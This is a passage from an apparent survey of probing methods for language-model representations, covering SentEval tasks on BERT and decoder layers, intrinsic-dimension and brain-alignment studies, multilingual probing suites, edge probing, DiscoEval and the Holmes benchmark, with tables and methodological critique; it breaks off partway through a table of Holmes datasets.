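The best-known layer-by-layer study is *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019). They ran all ten tasks on each of the 12 layers of BERT's base version, using the start marker's vector, and used the SentEval toolkit to search for the best probe settings. They also tested a copy of BERT with random weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

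| Task | Layer 1 | Best layer | Score at best layer | Layer 12 | Untrained, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 93.9 | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 | 90.9 |
| WC | 24.9 | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 | 0.1 |
| TreeDepth | 35.9 | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 | 27.8 |
| TopConst | 63.6 | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 | 39.3 |
| BShift | 50.3 | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 50.0 |
| Tense | 82.2 | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 61.8 |
| SubjNum | 77.6 | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 | 63.8 |
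| ObjNum | 76.7 | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 | 60.3 |
| SOMO | 49.9 | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 49.9 |
| CoordInv | 53.9 | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 | 49.5 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT has surface information in its bottom layers, syntactic information in its middle layers and semantic information in its top layers. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, calls this conclusion surprising, because performance peaked at the last layer on only one semantic task. On three others, it peaked around the middle layers and then fell considerably.

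The objection is sound. SubjNum and ObjNum peak at layers 6 and 7, like TreeDepth and TopConst, while BShift, a syntactic task, peaks at layer 9, as late as CoordInv. The peak for Tense isn't meaningful, because its scores from layer 5 to layer 12 differ by at most half a point. The pattern looks more orderly if SubjNum and ObjNum count as grammatical tasks. The surface tasks then peak first, most of the grammatical tasks peak in the middle layers, and SOMO and CoordInv, which depend most on meaning, peak at layers 12 and 9. But then only two tasks support the claim about semantics.

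The low scores at layer 1 arise because the start marker begins with the same vector for every sentence, and only one layer has added information from the words to it. This is enough to predict sentence length but not to detect that two words have been swapped.

The untrained copy of BERT scored at chance on BShift, SOMO and CoordInv, while the untrained BiLSTM-max of 2018 had scored around 70%. But that network used pretrained word vectors, whereas Jawahar and colleagues randomised all of BERT's weights. For these three tasks, at least, nearly everything the probe detects in BERT comes from training.

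Sentence length is the exception. A probe predicts it with about 91% accuracy from every layer of the untrained copy, but with trained BERT the accuracy falls to 69.5% by the last layer. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training makes the model store more complex information at the expense of such basic features.

The same paper also includes a harder test of number, in which a probe had to predict whether a hidden verb was singular or plural from the vector at its position. When no noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb, the best layer reached 95.7%. With four such nouns in between, the best layer reached only 48.9%, which is below chance, and layer 1 fell to 20%. SubjNum doesn't separate sentences by difficulty in this way, so its 88% could hide a similar drop.

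*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) gives reason to doubt that good scores on these tasks require much knowledge of word order. It compared a model pre-trained on normal text with models pre-trained on text with scrambled word order. The normal model scored higher on two of the three syntactic tasks, but on only one of the five semantic tasks and neither of the surface tasks.

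### Decoders and the peak in intrinsic dimension

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, ran the tasks on much larger decoders: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. All five have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The researchers used the last token's vector at each layer.

They were trying to explain a geometric pattern. The intrinsic dimension of a set of vectors is the number of independent features needed to describe the set locally with little loss of information. Points along a curved wire in a room have three coordinates each, but their intrinsic dimension is 1, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any of them.

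The estimate relies on distances between neighbours. If points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the number of points within distance r of a given point grows in proportion to rᵈ. To take in twice as many neighbours, the distance has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/d), so

r₂ₖ / rₖ ≈ 2^(1/d)

where rₖ is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. The ratio is about 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. Cheng and colleagues measured such ratios, often with k around 32, and calculated the d that best fits them.

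The inputs were 20-token stretches of novels, Wikipedia articles and a mixed collection of text. The intrinsic dimension of the models' representations was tiny compared with their 4,096 dimensions, and in every model it rose to a peak and then fell. In four models the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Scrambling the text greatly reduced the peak, and untrained models had none, so the peak seems to reflect something the models learn to do with language.

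The researchers trained probes on every transformer layer for five of the ten tasks, using five random seeds, for a total of about 4,000 probes before any controls. Each probe had one hidden layer of 200 units. Each task took days to run, so they fixed the probe's settings in advance instead of searching for the best ones.

Accuracy on SentLen started to fall sharply where the peak in intrinsic dimension began, or shortly before. Accuracy on WC dropped after the first few layers, most clearly while the intrinsic dimension was rising, and partly recovered after the peak. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* found a similar dip with a different test, which had a linear probe identify each token from its own vector. Accuracy probably recovered because the later layers have to prepare a concrete next word.

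By contrast, accuracy on BShift, SOMO and CoordInv rose through the early layers, reached or approached its maximum within the peak, and then stayed roughly level. OLMo was a partial exception, as some of its scores rose again during a second peak near the last layers. Smaller and larger versions of Pythia (2.8 and 12 billion parameters) showed the same pattern. Accuracy at detecting sentiment and toxic comments also levelled off within the peak.

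Cheng and colleagues concluded that the peak marks a change from surface processing to abstract linguistic processing. The best evidence for this comes from OPT, though it is only one model. In the other four models the peak comes at a similar depth, so anything that happens about a third of the way through the network would coincide with it. In OPT the peak comes much later, and so do the fall in SentLen and the levelling-off of the other three tasks.

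The selection of tasks weakens the conclusion. The researchers dropped Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum because scores were near their ceiling at all layers, and they suspected that the models were exploiting spurious correlations. Averaged word vectors also do well on these tasks, which fits that suspicion. The researchers dropped TreeDepth and TopConst because the results were hard to interpret, which they attributed to the labels coming from an automatic parser. That is plausible, but removing tasks after seeing the results makes the findings look more consistent than they were across the full set. It also leaves BShift as the only syntactic task.

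In the three remaining tasks, apart from the surface ones, the probe must detect whether a program has altered the sentence. A model trained to predict the next word should assign low probability to many swapped or replaced words. If the last token's vector carried some trace of those low probabilities, a probe could do well on all three tasks without any richer analysis of syntax or meaning. Tasks on unaltered sentences would help to rule this out, but the researchers dropped the five available in SentEval.

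The researchers also repeated the experiments with shuffled labels. Accuracy was at chance, so they concluded that the information must be in the vectors and not in the probes. As explained earlier, this control is uninformative for whole sentences.

### Replication and brain activity

In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026), Baroni, Cheng and colleagues repeated BShift, SOMO and CoordInv on six decoders with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Gemma, Qwen and a newer OLMo. They call the results "somewhat noisy" but again found that accuracy tends to be highest within the peak. The replication isn't fully independent, since Baroni and Emily Cheng worked on both studies and Baroni also helped create the SentEval tasks.

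Most of the study uses no probes. The researchers wrote 50,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in their conjunctions, such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" and "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting", which nests one clause inside the other. With four clauses, the nested sentences had a higher intrinsic dimension than the flat ones, and in five of the six models the gap opened at or just before the peak. With two clauses, there was little or no gap. This comparison supports the link between the peak and sentence structure better than the probing curves do, because both sentences are intact and their words are almost identical.

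The same peak appears in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, a study of why a language model's middle layers best predict brain activity. Three people listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, and nine others heard a 30-minute podcast while electrodes recorded activity directly from their brains. The researchers ran the same words through OPT and Pythia models, in three sizes each, and fitted a linear map from each layer's vectors to the recordings. A layer's score was the correlation between predicted and measured activity on recordings not used to fit the map.

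Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better. Across the six language models, the rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and prediction performance was 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for electrode signals. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 13, while layer 14 best predicted fMRI and layer 11 best predicted electrode signals. The last layer was the best at predicting the next word in every language model, but it was never the best at predicting brain activity.

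The researchers used SentEval tasks to identify what the peak layers contain. They used the same five tasks and last-token vectors as Cheng and colleagues, but with linear probes instead of networks. They trained each probe for 15 rounds and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. Scores on BShift, SOMO and CoordInv were again highest near the peak, while scores on the surface tasks had no clear relation to it.

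The paper argues from this that "meaning abstraction" drives the similarity between models and brains. Its figures label the three tasks together as "semantic", although BShift only swaps neighbouring words, and the same objection about altered sentences applies to all three. Evidence from outside SentEval does support the argument. The researchers built random features of the input words with an intrinsic dimension as high as that of the best model layers, and these predicted fMRI signals poorly, with correlations levelling off around 0.04 compared with more than 0.1 for the models. High dimension alone therefore doesn't explain the models' better predictions. The models must have learned something that improves them, but three tasks on altered sentences can't show that it is meaning.

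### An encoder that receives the parse tree

*Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* uses the tasks for their original purpose, comparing sentence embeddings. Its encoder is a small network that follows the parse tree, combining pairs of neighbouring words into phrase vectors, then phrases into larger phrases, until it has a vector for the whole sentence. The word vectors come from GloVe, RoBERTa or Llama, and the researchers trained the network on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences without human labels. As a baseline, they averaged the same word vectors. The probe had one hidden layer of 100 units.

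| Task | RoBERTa, averaged | RoBERTa, tree network | Llama, averaged | Llama, tree network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 82.1 | 94.8 | 77.7 | 93.9 |
| TreeDepth | 42.9 | 48.8 | 39.9 | 49.3 |
| TopConst | 75.0 | 87.1 | 82.2 | 87.5 |
| Tense | 87.6 | 88.4 | 85.5 | 86.9 |
| SubjNum | 86.5 | 91.6 | 88.4 | 90.9 |
| ObjNum | 84.2 | 88.7 | 84.8 | 88.6 |
| CoordInv | 73.2 | 73.9 | 74.9 | 72.0 |
| Average of these seven | 75.9 | 81.9 | 76.2 | 81.3 |
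| WC | 62.6 | 40.9 | 55.6 | 25.4 |

The researchers conclude that their embeddings encode richer linguistic information than the alternatives. But the network receives a parse tree from one parser as input, and another parser produced the labels for five of the seven tasks. The two parsers will agree on most sentences, so on TopConst the probe has to recover information that was in the network's input. The surprising result is on TreeDepth, where the probe gets fewer than half the labels right even though the network processes every level of the tree.

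CoordInv is the only task in the average that depends on neither length nor a parser. On this task, the tree network gains less than a point over averaged RoBERTa vectors and loses almost three points to averaged Llama vectors. But it gains 14 points over averaged GloVe vectors, which don't reflect word order.

BShift and SOMO would have been useful for the same reason, but the researchers left them out to avoid parser errors. This worry is justified for BShift, where a swap can easily produce a different parse tree. It is less convincing for SOMO, because the replacement word has the same part of speech as the original, so the tree should usually stay the same.

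The researchers also excluded WC from the average, arguing that its 1,000 classes encourage overfitting and that recent models do worse on it than simple word counts do. This decision changes the ranking. On the seven tasks, SBERT-WK, an older method that builds sentence vectors from BERT's layers, averages 78.4%, and the tree network on RoBERTa averages 81.9%. With WC included, SBERT-WK averages 78.3% and the tree network 76.8%. Such different tasks have no natural weighting, so neither set of averages shows which embedding holds more linguistic information.

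A recent version of SBERT and SimCSE, two embedding models built for measuring similarity in meaning, scored near the bottom. They averaged 65.3% and 64.5% on the seven tasks, about the same as averaged GloVe vectors. Both are far more useful than GloVe in practice, so a low average on these tasks does not mean that an embedding is bad.

### Which scores are comparable

The four main studies differ in almost every part of the procedure.

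| Study | Vector | Layers | Probe | Tasks | Length classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jawahar and colleagues | Start marker | All 12 | Settings found by search | 10 | Six |
| Cheng and colleagues | Last token | All 32 | 200 hidden units | 5 | Five |
| *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* | Last token | All, 12 to 40 | Linear | 5 | Three |
| *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (baselines) | Average | One | 100 hidden units | 8 | Six |

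Scores on SentLen are the least comparable. Guessing gets 33% with three equal classes but 17% with six. Merging classes also removes boundaries between length ranges, where the decisions are hardest. Suppose a probe gets 80% right with six classes and its errors are spread evenly over the five boundaries. Merging the classes in pairs leaves two boundaries and two-fifths of the errors, so the same predictions score 92%. Cheng and colleagues mention five classes, which is puzzling because the released data they used has six. They may have merged two classes or miscounted.

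The amount of training data can also differ. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) used seven of the tasks with only 1,200 sentences per class, on the grounds that the full datasets are usually hundreds of times larger than necessary for a significant comparison. That is true for large differences between models, but not for the one- or two-point gaps between many encoders.

Separate studies can agree well when they use the same model and type of vector. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* reports 50% on WC for BERT's start marker, within a point of the 49.1% that Jawahar and colleagues found at the last layer. For RoBERTa, it reports 82.1% on SentLen, compared with the 82.0% that Giorgi and colleagues published six years earlier, although the two differ by three points on WC. Differences of more than a few points between scores matched this closely in model and vector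 type are probably meaningful.

For the decoder studies, the shapes of the curves are comparable but their heights are not, because Cheng and colleagues and the brain study used different probes. Both tested Pythia-6.9B with last-token vectors, so it is reasonable to compare the layers at which BShift levels off.

Comparing single scores across the other studies can be misleading. On CoordInv, BERT reaches 78.7% in the 2019 study and Llama 74.9% in the 2026 one, but this doesn't show that BERT is better at detecting reversed clauses. BERT's score is the best of 12 layers and comes from a vector computed from the whole sentence. Llama's comes from an average of vectors, and those for the first clause were computed before the model had processed the second.

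## Suites for other languages, for words and for discourse

In each SentEval probing task, a classifier predicts one label from one vector that represents one English sentence. From 2019 on, researchers relaxed each of these limits. Adapting the tasks to other languages required more than new text, because several of the labels depend on English grammar or on tools that exist for few other languages.

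### Dependency trees instead of phrase trees

*Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-Probe* presents nine of the ten tasks in English, French, German, Spanish and Russian, with 120,000 sentences per task, as in SentEval. No sentence appears in more than one task, so each language needed a lot of text, and the Arabic Wikipedia was too small to supply it.

The biggest change was to TreeDepth. SentEval measures depth in a tree of phrases, but the parsers available for many languages produce dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on instead of grouping words into phrases. In "I think he knows she left", "she" depends on "left", "left" on "knows" and "knows" on "think", so the longest chain has four words. The phrase tree of the same sentence has a depth of 10. An embedded clause adds three levels to the phrase tree and only one to the dependency tree, so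 TreeDepth scores based on the two kinds of tree aren't comparable.

The simplified length control balances tree depths within each length range. It is probably a little weaker than the original because longer sentences will still tend to have deeper trees within a range such as five to eight words.

The researchers trained six English encoders to judge entailment. They then trained encoders for each of the other languages to give a sentence a vector close to the one the English encoder gives its English translation. The table shows the probe's accuracy in per cent for the BiLSTM-max encoders.

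| Task | English | German | Spanish | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 51 | 68 | 67 | 61 | 65 |
| WC | 30 | 28 | 28 | 31 | 22 |
| TreeDepth | 42 | 37 | 44 | 40 | 33 |
| BShift | 54 | 57 | 55 | 53 | 57 |
| Tense | 82 | 82 | 85 | 84 | 76 |
| SubjNum | 73 | 69 | 76 | 80 | 61 |
| ObjNum | 65 | 64 | 69 | 70 | 57 |
| SOMO | 50 | 51 | 53 | 50 | 51 |
| CoordInv | 74 | 80 | 75 | 78 | 65 |

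Encoders trained only to imitate the English ones sometimes outscored them, most clearly on SentLen. The researchers also report an improvement on both number tasks, but their figures show it only for French and Spanish. German scores were mostly a little lower than English ones, and Russian scores were much lower.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of imitation, because the test sentences changed along with the encoder. French and Spanish articles usually show whether a noun is singular or plural ("le chat", "les chats"), while English "the" doesn't, so the French and Spanish test sentences may have contained more clues to number. Probing an encoder trained directly on French entailment data would help separate the two explanations.

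### Swapped words in Russian and Polish

In English, swapping two neighbouring words, as BShift does, nearly always produces an error. Mikhailov and colleagues found a Russian sentence in the X-Probe data that begins "Fedra zatem povesilas'" ("Phaedra later hanged herself"). Its label marks the word order as wrong, but the sentence is acceptable. Russian word endings show how the words fit together, so their order can vary much more than in English, where "Phaedra hanged later herself" is wrong.

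The label is still an accurate record of what the program did, but it no longer marks an error. This limits the score that knowledge of grammar can earn. Suppose that a share q of the swaps produces acceptable sentences. A reader who judges grammar perfectly will accept all the intact sentences and also, wrongly, those swapped ones. With half the sentences intact, the reader's accuracy is

1 − q/2

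If half of the swaps leave the sentence grammatical, a perfect judge of grammar scores 75%. A probe can do better only by using other traces of the swap, such as rare word pairs. The scores did not reveal this problem, since the six encoders reached 57% to 58% on the Russian task and 54% to 57% on the English one.

Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska (2019), in *Empirical Linguistic Study of Sentence Embeddings*, left BShift out of their suite for Polish and English. They had tried several kinds of swap on one Polish sentence, and Polish speakers accepted most of the results. One sentence is weak evidence, but the speakers' judgments are consistent with the relatively free word order of Polish.

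Mikhailov and colleagues' version of the task, NShift, reverses only patterns in which the word order is fixed. For example, one sentence has "shkolu v" ("school to") instead of "v shkolu" ("to school"). Linear probes on five multilingual models scored 79% to 87%, while simple classifiers without a language model scored 50% to 53%.

### A matched suite for Polish and English

Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska took the sentences for both languages from a collection of nearly four million translated sentence pairs, so that the two sets would be similar in genre and complexity. Each of their nine tasks has 90,000 sentences per language.

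They also had to replace TopConst, whose labels list the main phrases in order, because a phrase's position largely determines its grammatical function in English but not in Polish. Their replacement, TopDeps, uses the unordered set of relations between the main verb and its dependents. In "She has starred with many leading actors", these are an auxiliary, a subject and an oblique phrase ("with many leading actors"). They added two new tasks, one to detect whether the main clause is passive and one to classify the sentence as a question, a command or something else.

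On nearly every probing task, the best vectors came from inside a dependency parser. The same parser design had produced the labels, which the researchers call "a kind of information leak". On TopDeps in English, the parser's vectors scored 94%, compared with 83% for the next best embedding, the translation-based encoder LASER. The encoder that copied the Stanford Parser had the same advantage in 2018.

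In one of two comparisons between the languages, the researchers correlated each embedding's scores across tasks in English with its scores in Polish. All the correlations were high, but this is weak evidence of similarity because some tasks are hard for every embedding. TreeDepth scores, for example, would be among the lowest in both languages even if the embeddings had little else in common.

The more useful comparison is whether the same embeddings do well on a given task in both languages. These correlations were also high, except for sentence type and the two downstream tasks. Most scores on sentence type were above 95%, so small differences could change how the embeddings ranked.

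### RuSentEval

Some of RuSentEval's 14 tasks test distinctions that matter in Russian and have no counterpart in SentEval. Two test the grammatical gender of the subject and the object. Another tests aspect, which shows whether a verb presents an action as completed. ImpersonalSent tests whether a sentence lacks a grammatical subject, as in "smerkaetsya" ("it is getting dark"). Gapping tests whether a clause omits a repeated verb, as in "I went twice, my sister three times".

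The word-content task also changed to use dictionary forms as labels, because Russian words have many inflected forms. A sentence containing "spal" ("slept") is labeled "spat'" ("to sleep"), so the probe has to connect different forms of the word.

The table compares the best linear probe on any layer of the five models with the best simple baseline. The baselines use either averaged fastText vectors or counts of character sequences and word pieces.

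| Task | Best baseline (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 64.0 | 96.2 |
| Word content | 70.8 | 88.0 |
| Coordination or subordination | 96.9 | 99.3 |
| Impersonal sentence | 78.7 | 92.6 |
| Tree depth | 35.7 | 46.5 |
| Gapping | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Swapped words (NShift) | 53.2 | 86.9 |
| Subject number | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| Subject gender | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Object number | 82.3 | 83.7 |
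| Object gender | 71.0 | 71.8 |
| Voice | 78.2 | 77.7 |
| Aspect | 90.8 | 95.9 |
| Tense | 97.7 | 99.8 |

The last seven tasks make up the "semantic" group. On six of them, the best model beats the best baseline by at most about two points, and on subject number and voice it scores slightly lower. Character counts alone give 97.7% on tense, which is unsurprising because most Russian past-tense verbs end in "l" or in "l" and a vowel. These six tasks are therefore of little use for measuring what a language model adds. NShift, impersonal sentences and gapping are more informative.

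The tree depth scores need a different correction. Mikhailov and colleagues describe their classes as balanced, but by their own statistics one of the five depths accounts for 32.9% of the sentences. The best score, 46.5%, is therefore about 14 points above what always guessing that depth would achieve. If the five classes were equal, it would be 26 points above chance.

Word order was also easiest to detect at different layers in different models. For both the Russian and the English task, the best layer was 5 of 12 in LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder, and 12 in the encoder of the translation model mBART. The order of layers that Jawahar and colleagues reported for BERT therefore does not hold for all transformers.

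### Translating the English datasets

Another way to cover a new language is to translate the existing sentences. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* translates the sentences for SentLen, TreeDepth, TopConst and CoordInv into French and Chinese, then recomputes the labels. For SentLen, it recounts the tokens with rules suited to each language, which matters for Chinese because Chinese is written without spaces between words.

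A parser can supply new TreeDepth and TopConst labels for translated sentences. CoordInv is harder because its label records whether a program reversed the order of two clauses in the English sentence. This can't be determined for certain from the translation, so the English label has to be reused, even though the translator may have removed the awkwardness that made the reversal detectable.

The researchers left out the tense and number tasks, which would have been harder still. Chinese verbs have no tense endings and most nouns have no plural form, so a normal Chinese translation of "The hobbits waited patiently" may mark neither the past tense nor the plural.

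The study used the tasks to test a model after zeroing the 1% of its parameters that seemed most important across all three languages. Probing scores fell on every task in every language, most of all on TopConst and CoordInv. The researchers concluded that these parameters support more than surface statistics.

The damage was too severe for the results to give that conclusion much support. In one model, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, and this model's vocabulary has only about 150,000 tokens, so its predictions had become worse than random guessing. A fall in probing scores after such damage is little evidence of which linguistic information those parameters supported.

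### Edge probing: labels for parts of a sentence

The suites described so far give the probe one vector for the whole sentence. *What do you learn from context?* introduced edge probing, in which the probe receives the vectors for one or two marked spans of text and predicts a label for the single span or for the relation between the two.

This fills the largest gap in SentEval, which doesn't test who did what to whom. In "The dog bit the man yesterday", one example marks "bit" and "the dog", and the correct label is agent. Another marks "bit" and "the man", and the correct label is patient, the one affected. Swapping the two nouns changes these labels but not SentEval's.

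The probe combines the vectors inside each span into one, joins the results, and passes them to a small neural network. It has no access to vectors outside the spans, so anything it learns about the rest of the sentence must come from context the model has already encoded in those vectors. The labels come from existing datasets. Five of the eight types of task use OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus. The probe receives the correct spans as input, so the tasks test whether it can label them, not find them.

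The researchers tested ELMo, BERT, GPT (an early OpenAI decoder) and CoVe, an encoder trained on translation. For each, they also trained a probe on vectors that ignore context. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds.

| Task | What the probe predicts | BERT-large, no context | BERT-large, with context |
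|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Category of a word | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | Type of a phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | Relation of a word to the one it depends on | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Named entities | Person, organisation, place and so on | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | Role of a phrase in an event | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference, OntoNotes | Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 |
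| Coreference, Winograd | The same, for pronouns that syntax leaves ambiguous | 53.0 | 61.4 |
| Proto-roles, first dataset | Properties such as awareness of the event | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Proto-roles, second dataset | The same kind of properties | 81.6 | 84.1 |
| Relation classification | Relations such as cause and effect | 56.2 | 82.4 |

The researchers concluded that context helps mainly with syntax and much less with meaning. This describes ELMo fairly well, since it gained 15.4 points on constituents and 8.7 on OntoNotes coreference. BERT-large gained 18.0 and 15.7, so the difference nearly disappears on these two tasks. The proto-role tasks fit the conclusion better. The Winograd gain is uncertain because the margin of error for BERT-large is about six points.

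Relation classification had the largest gain, although it is meant to require reasoning about meaning. Many of its relations have an obvious keyword, such as "caused". Adding a list of the sentence's words to the context-free baseline recovered more than 70% of ELMo's advantage.

Much of what context adds also comes from nearby words. A baseline that could use two neighbouring words on each side closed 79% of the gap between context-free vectors and full ELMo, averaged over the tasks. It matched ELMo on constituents but fell further short on coreference and proto-roles, where the relevant words may be far apart.

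### LINSPECTOR: the grammar inside a word

Some languages express in one word what takes several in English. The Turkish word "evlerimizde" means "in our houses", and its parts mark the plural, the owner and the location. A single label for the sentence would leave out most of this.

*LINSPECTOR* (Şahin, Vania and colleagues, 2020) is a suite of 15 word-level tasks covering 24 languages. The probe receives a word's vector and predicts a property such as case, tense, gender, polarity (whether the form is negative) or possession. In another task, TagCount, it predicts how many grammatical features the word expresses.

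Treebanks, which are collections of sentences with annotated grammar, didn't have enough data for all these languages, so the researchers used UniMorph, a database that lists inflected words with their features. According to *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, they used only 10,000 examples for each combination of task and language, and excluded combinations with fewer. Their final experiments covered Finnish, German, Spanish, Russian and Turkish. In the languages with the richest word structure, several tasks correlated positively with downstream performance.

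A word on its own is often ambiguous. For example, English "cut" can be a present-tense verb, a past-tense verb or a noun. Word lists suit vectors that are the same in every context, but they can't test whether a model uses the rest of the sentence to resolve the ambiguity.

The tasks are still in use. *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models* (2025) reports LINSPECTOR scores layer by layer for models that process text as images. *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021) tests transfer between languages, using probes trained on seven languages to label words in six others.

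### DiscoEval: more than one sentence

Chen, Chu and Gimpel (2019) extended the method to discourse with DiscoEval, a suite about how sentences form a text. Some of its tasks need no annotation because the labels come from the original documents. In one, a program takes five consecutive sentences and moves one to the front, and the classifier predicts where it came from. In another, the classifier decides whether two sentences are in their original order. In a third, it decides whether a passage contains a sentence from a different document.

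Other tasks use texts in which linguists have labelled discourse relations, such as cause or contrast. Some of these relations have an explicit signal like "because", but readers have to infer the others.

The encoder still processes each sentence separately, and the classifier receives a combination of the resulting vectors. For two sentences with vectors x₁ and x₂, the input to the ordering task is

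[x₁, x₂, x₁ − x₂]

The score therefore shows how much information each sentence's own vector contains about its place in a text. For example, a classifier can put "Helen had lost her keys" and "She broke a window" in order using only the name in one sentence and the pronoun at the start of the other. It can do this without identifying "she" as Helen or the lost keys as the reason for the broken window.

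This design suited the sentence encoders of 2019. A current language model can process the whole passage at once, so its vectors for the second sentence reflect the first. Encoding the sentences one at a time removes that context, and a low score may then not reflect how well the model handles connected text.

### Tasks generated from treebanks

All these suites took considerable work for each new language or property. *Universal and Independent* (Serikov, Protasov and colleagues, 2022) automated that work with the Universal Dependencies treebanks, which annotate many languages under one scheme. The program produced 1,927 datasets covering 104 languages and 80 grammatical features, all in SentEval's format. Running the probes on every dataset took ten hours on one graphics processor.

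For each feature, such as tense or number, the program collects the sentences in which some word has a value for it and labels each sentence with that value. If several words have one, it uses the value of the word closest to the root of the dependency tree. In "That too was stopped", the root is "stopped", whose annotation includes "Tense=Past", so the label is "Past".

That label is correct, but partly by luck. "Stopped" is a participle here, and the English treebank annotates such participles as past whatever the tense of the sentence. The same rule would also label "That is stopped" as "Past". SentEval's Tense task avoids this error because it relies on verb tags that distinguish participles from past-tense forms, but a rule that works for every feature in every language can't account for such details.

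The amount of data across all features ranges from over a million examples for Latin to 79 for Akuntsu, a language of the Brazilian Amazon. The program divides these 79 among features and then into training, validation and test sets, so a single test sentence can change a score by many points. Serikov and colleagues ran each classifier five times and averaged the results, which they describe as a control task. Averaging reduces random variation between runs, but it can't make up for a tiny test set and, unlike Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, it doesn't measure memorisation.

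Many of the datasets are also unbalanced. The researchers scored performance on them with a version of F1 that weights each class by its size. If 95% of the labels have the same value, always predicting that value scores about 93%. Two of the ten features that multilingual BERT appeared to handle best, Agglutination and Mutation, are highly unbalanced.

This weakens the main finding that multilingual BERT does better on features common in European languages than on others. The ten features with the lowest scores include noun classes and the Hebrew verb patterns called binyanim, which European languages mostly lack. But these features have more possible values than a typical two-way contrast, so lower scores are expected. A fair comparison would need scores relative to a baseline for each dataset.

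The researchers also found that performance differed significantly between language families but not between scripts. Their classification has at least one mistake, since it lists the Mayan language K'iche' as Indo-European. They acknowledge that the available features and the amount of data also vary between languages, and either could produce a difference between families.

Such broad coverage depends on existing annotation. The version of Universal Dependencies used in the framework included 172 languages, out of more than 4,000 with a writing system, and only 104 had data that the program could turn into tasks. Errors and inconsistencies in the treebanks carry over into the labels. The framework is most useful for finding patterns worth checking, such as a feature whose scores drop sharply in one language. A linguist can then test the pattern with a carefully built dataset.

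Its coverage of linguistic phenomena is much narrower than its coverage of languages. The 80 features mostly concern the forms of words, and the researchers left syntactic relations for future work. Semantic roles and discourse relations require other kinds of annotation, which are scarce in most languages. *Holmes* therefore covers a wider range of phenomena in English alone, pooling datasets from many earlier studies.

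## Holmes and the case for broader coverage

Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues built the Holmes benchmark because they thought probing studies had produced many results that nobody could combine. *Holmes*, the 2024 paper that introduces the benchmark, supports this claim with a survey of earlier work.

### The survey of 274 studies

The survey began with about 28,000 papers from 2015 to August 2023, most of them from the main conferences on language processing. A program picked out 493 that had "probe" or "probing" in the title or used the words often enough in the text. The researchers then checked these by hand and dropped those that used the words in another sense, such as a paper about hash tables. After adding important studies that the search had missed, including early ones that called a probe a "diagnostic classifier", they had 274 studies.

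Together the studies covered 289 tasks and 161 models, but most combinations of task and model were untested. Researchers had run 72% of the tasks on BERT and only 42% on RoBERTa, and just three models had been tested on more than 20% of the tasks. Part-of-speech tagging, the most popular task, had been run on only 23% of the models. The studies rarely included larger models such as Llama-2 and Pythia, or models trained to follow instructions.

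These gaps make it hard to compare models. If one study finds tense in BERT's vectors and another finds coreference in GPT-2's, a reader can't tell whether the two models differ, because each study chose its own sentences and probe. The gaps also limit what researchers know about probing itself, since only an eighth of the studies dealt with its problems, and those used just 24 models and 36 tasks.

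The survey's citation counts don't support its conclusion that other fields have paid little attention to probing. For each study, Waldis and colleagues divided the number of citations from other probing studies by the number of all its other citations. The average ratio was 0.1, which means that citations from outside the probing literature outnumber those from within it by about ten to one. The ratio does support their related point that probing studies rarely cite each other.

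*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a later review, found a similar concentration in 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of transformer models, with a cut-off at the end of July 2025. English was the only language in 69% of the articles, and 30% of the results came from BERT (58% including its variants). Only 42 studies used a benchmark; 29 of them used BLiMP and one used Holmes.

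That single use is weak evidence about Holmes, because the suite had been out for little more than a year and the review covers only syntax and excludes encoder-decoder models. But probing had become less common by then, possibly because researchers had grown more aware of its limitations, so Holmes was released when fewer people wanted a probing suite.

### What Holmes contains

Holmes has 208 datasets, all in English, which test 66 linguistic phenomena. Waldis and colleagues sort the phenomena into five types.

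| Type | Datasets | Examples of what the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 19 | Whether a verb agrees with its subject |
| Syntax | 75 | A word's part of speech, the depth of a parse tree |
| Semantics | 67 | The role of a phrase in an event, whether a phrase is a metaphor |
| Reasoning | 19 | Whether a sentence is negated, which words a negation applies to |
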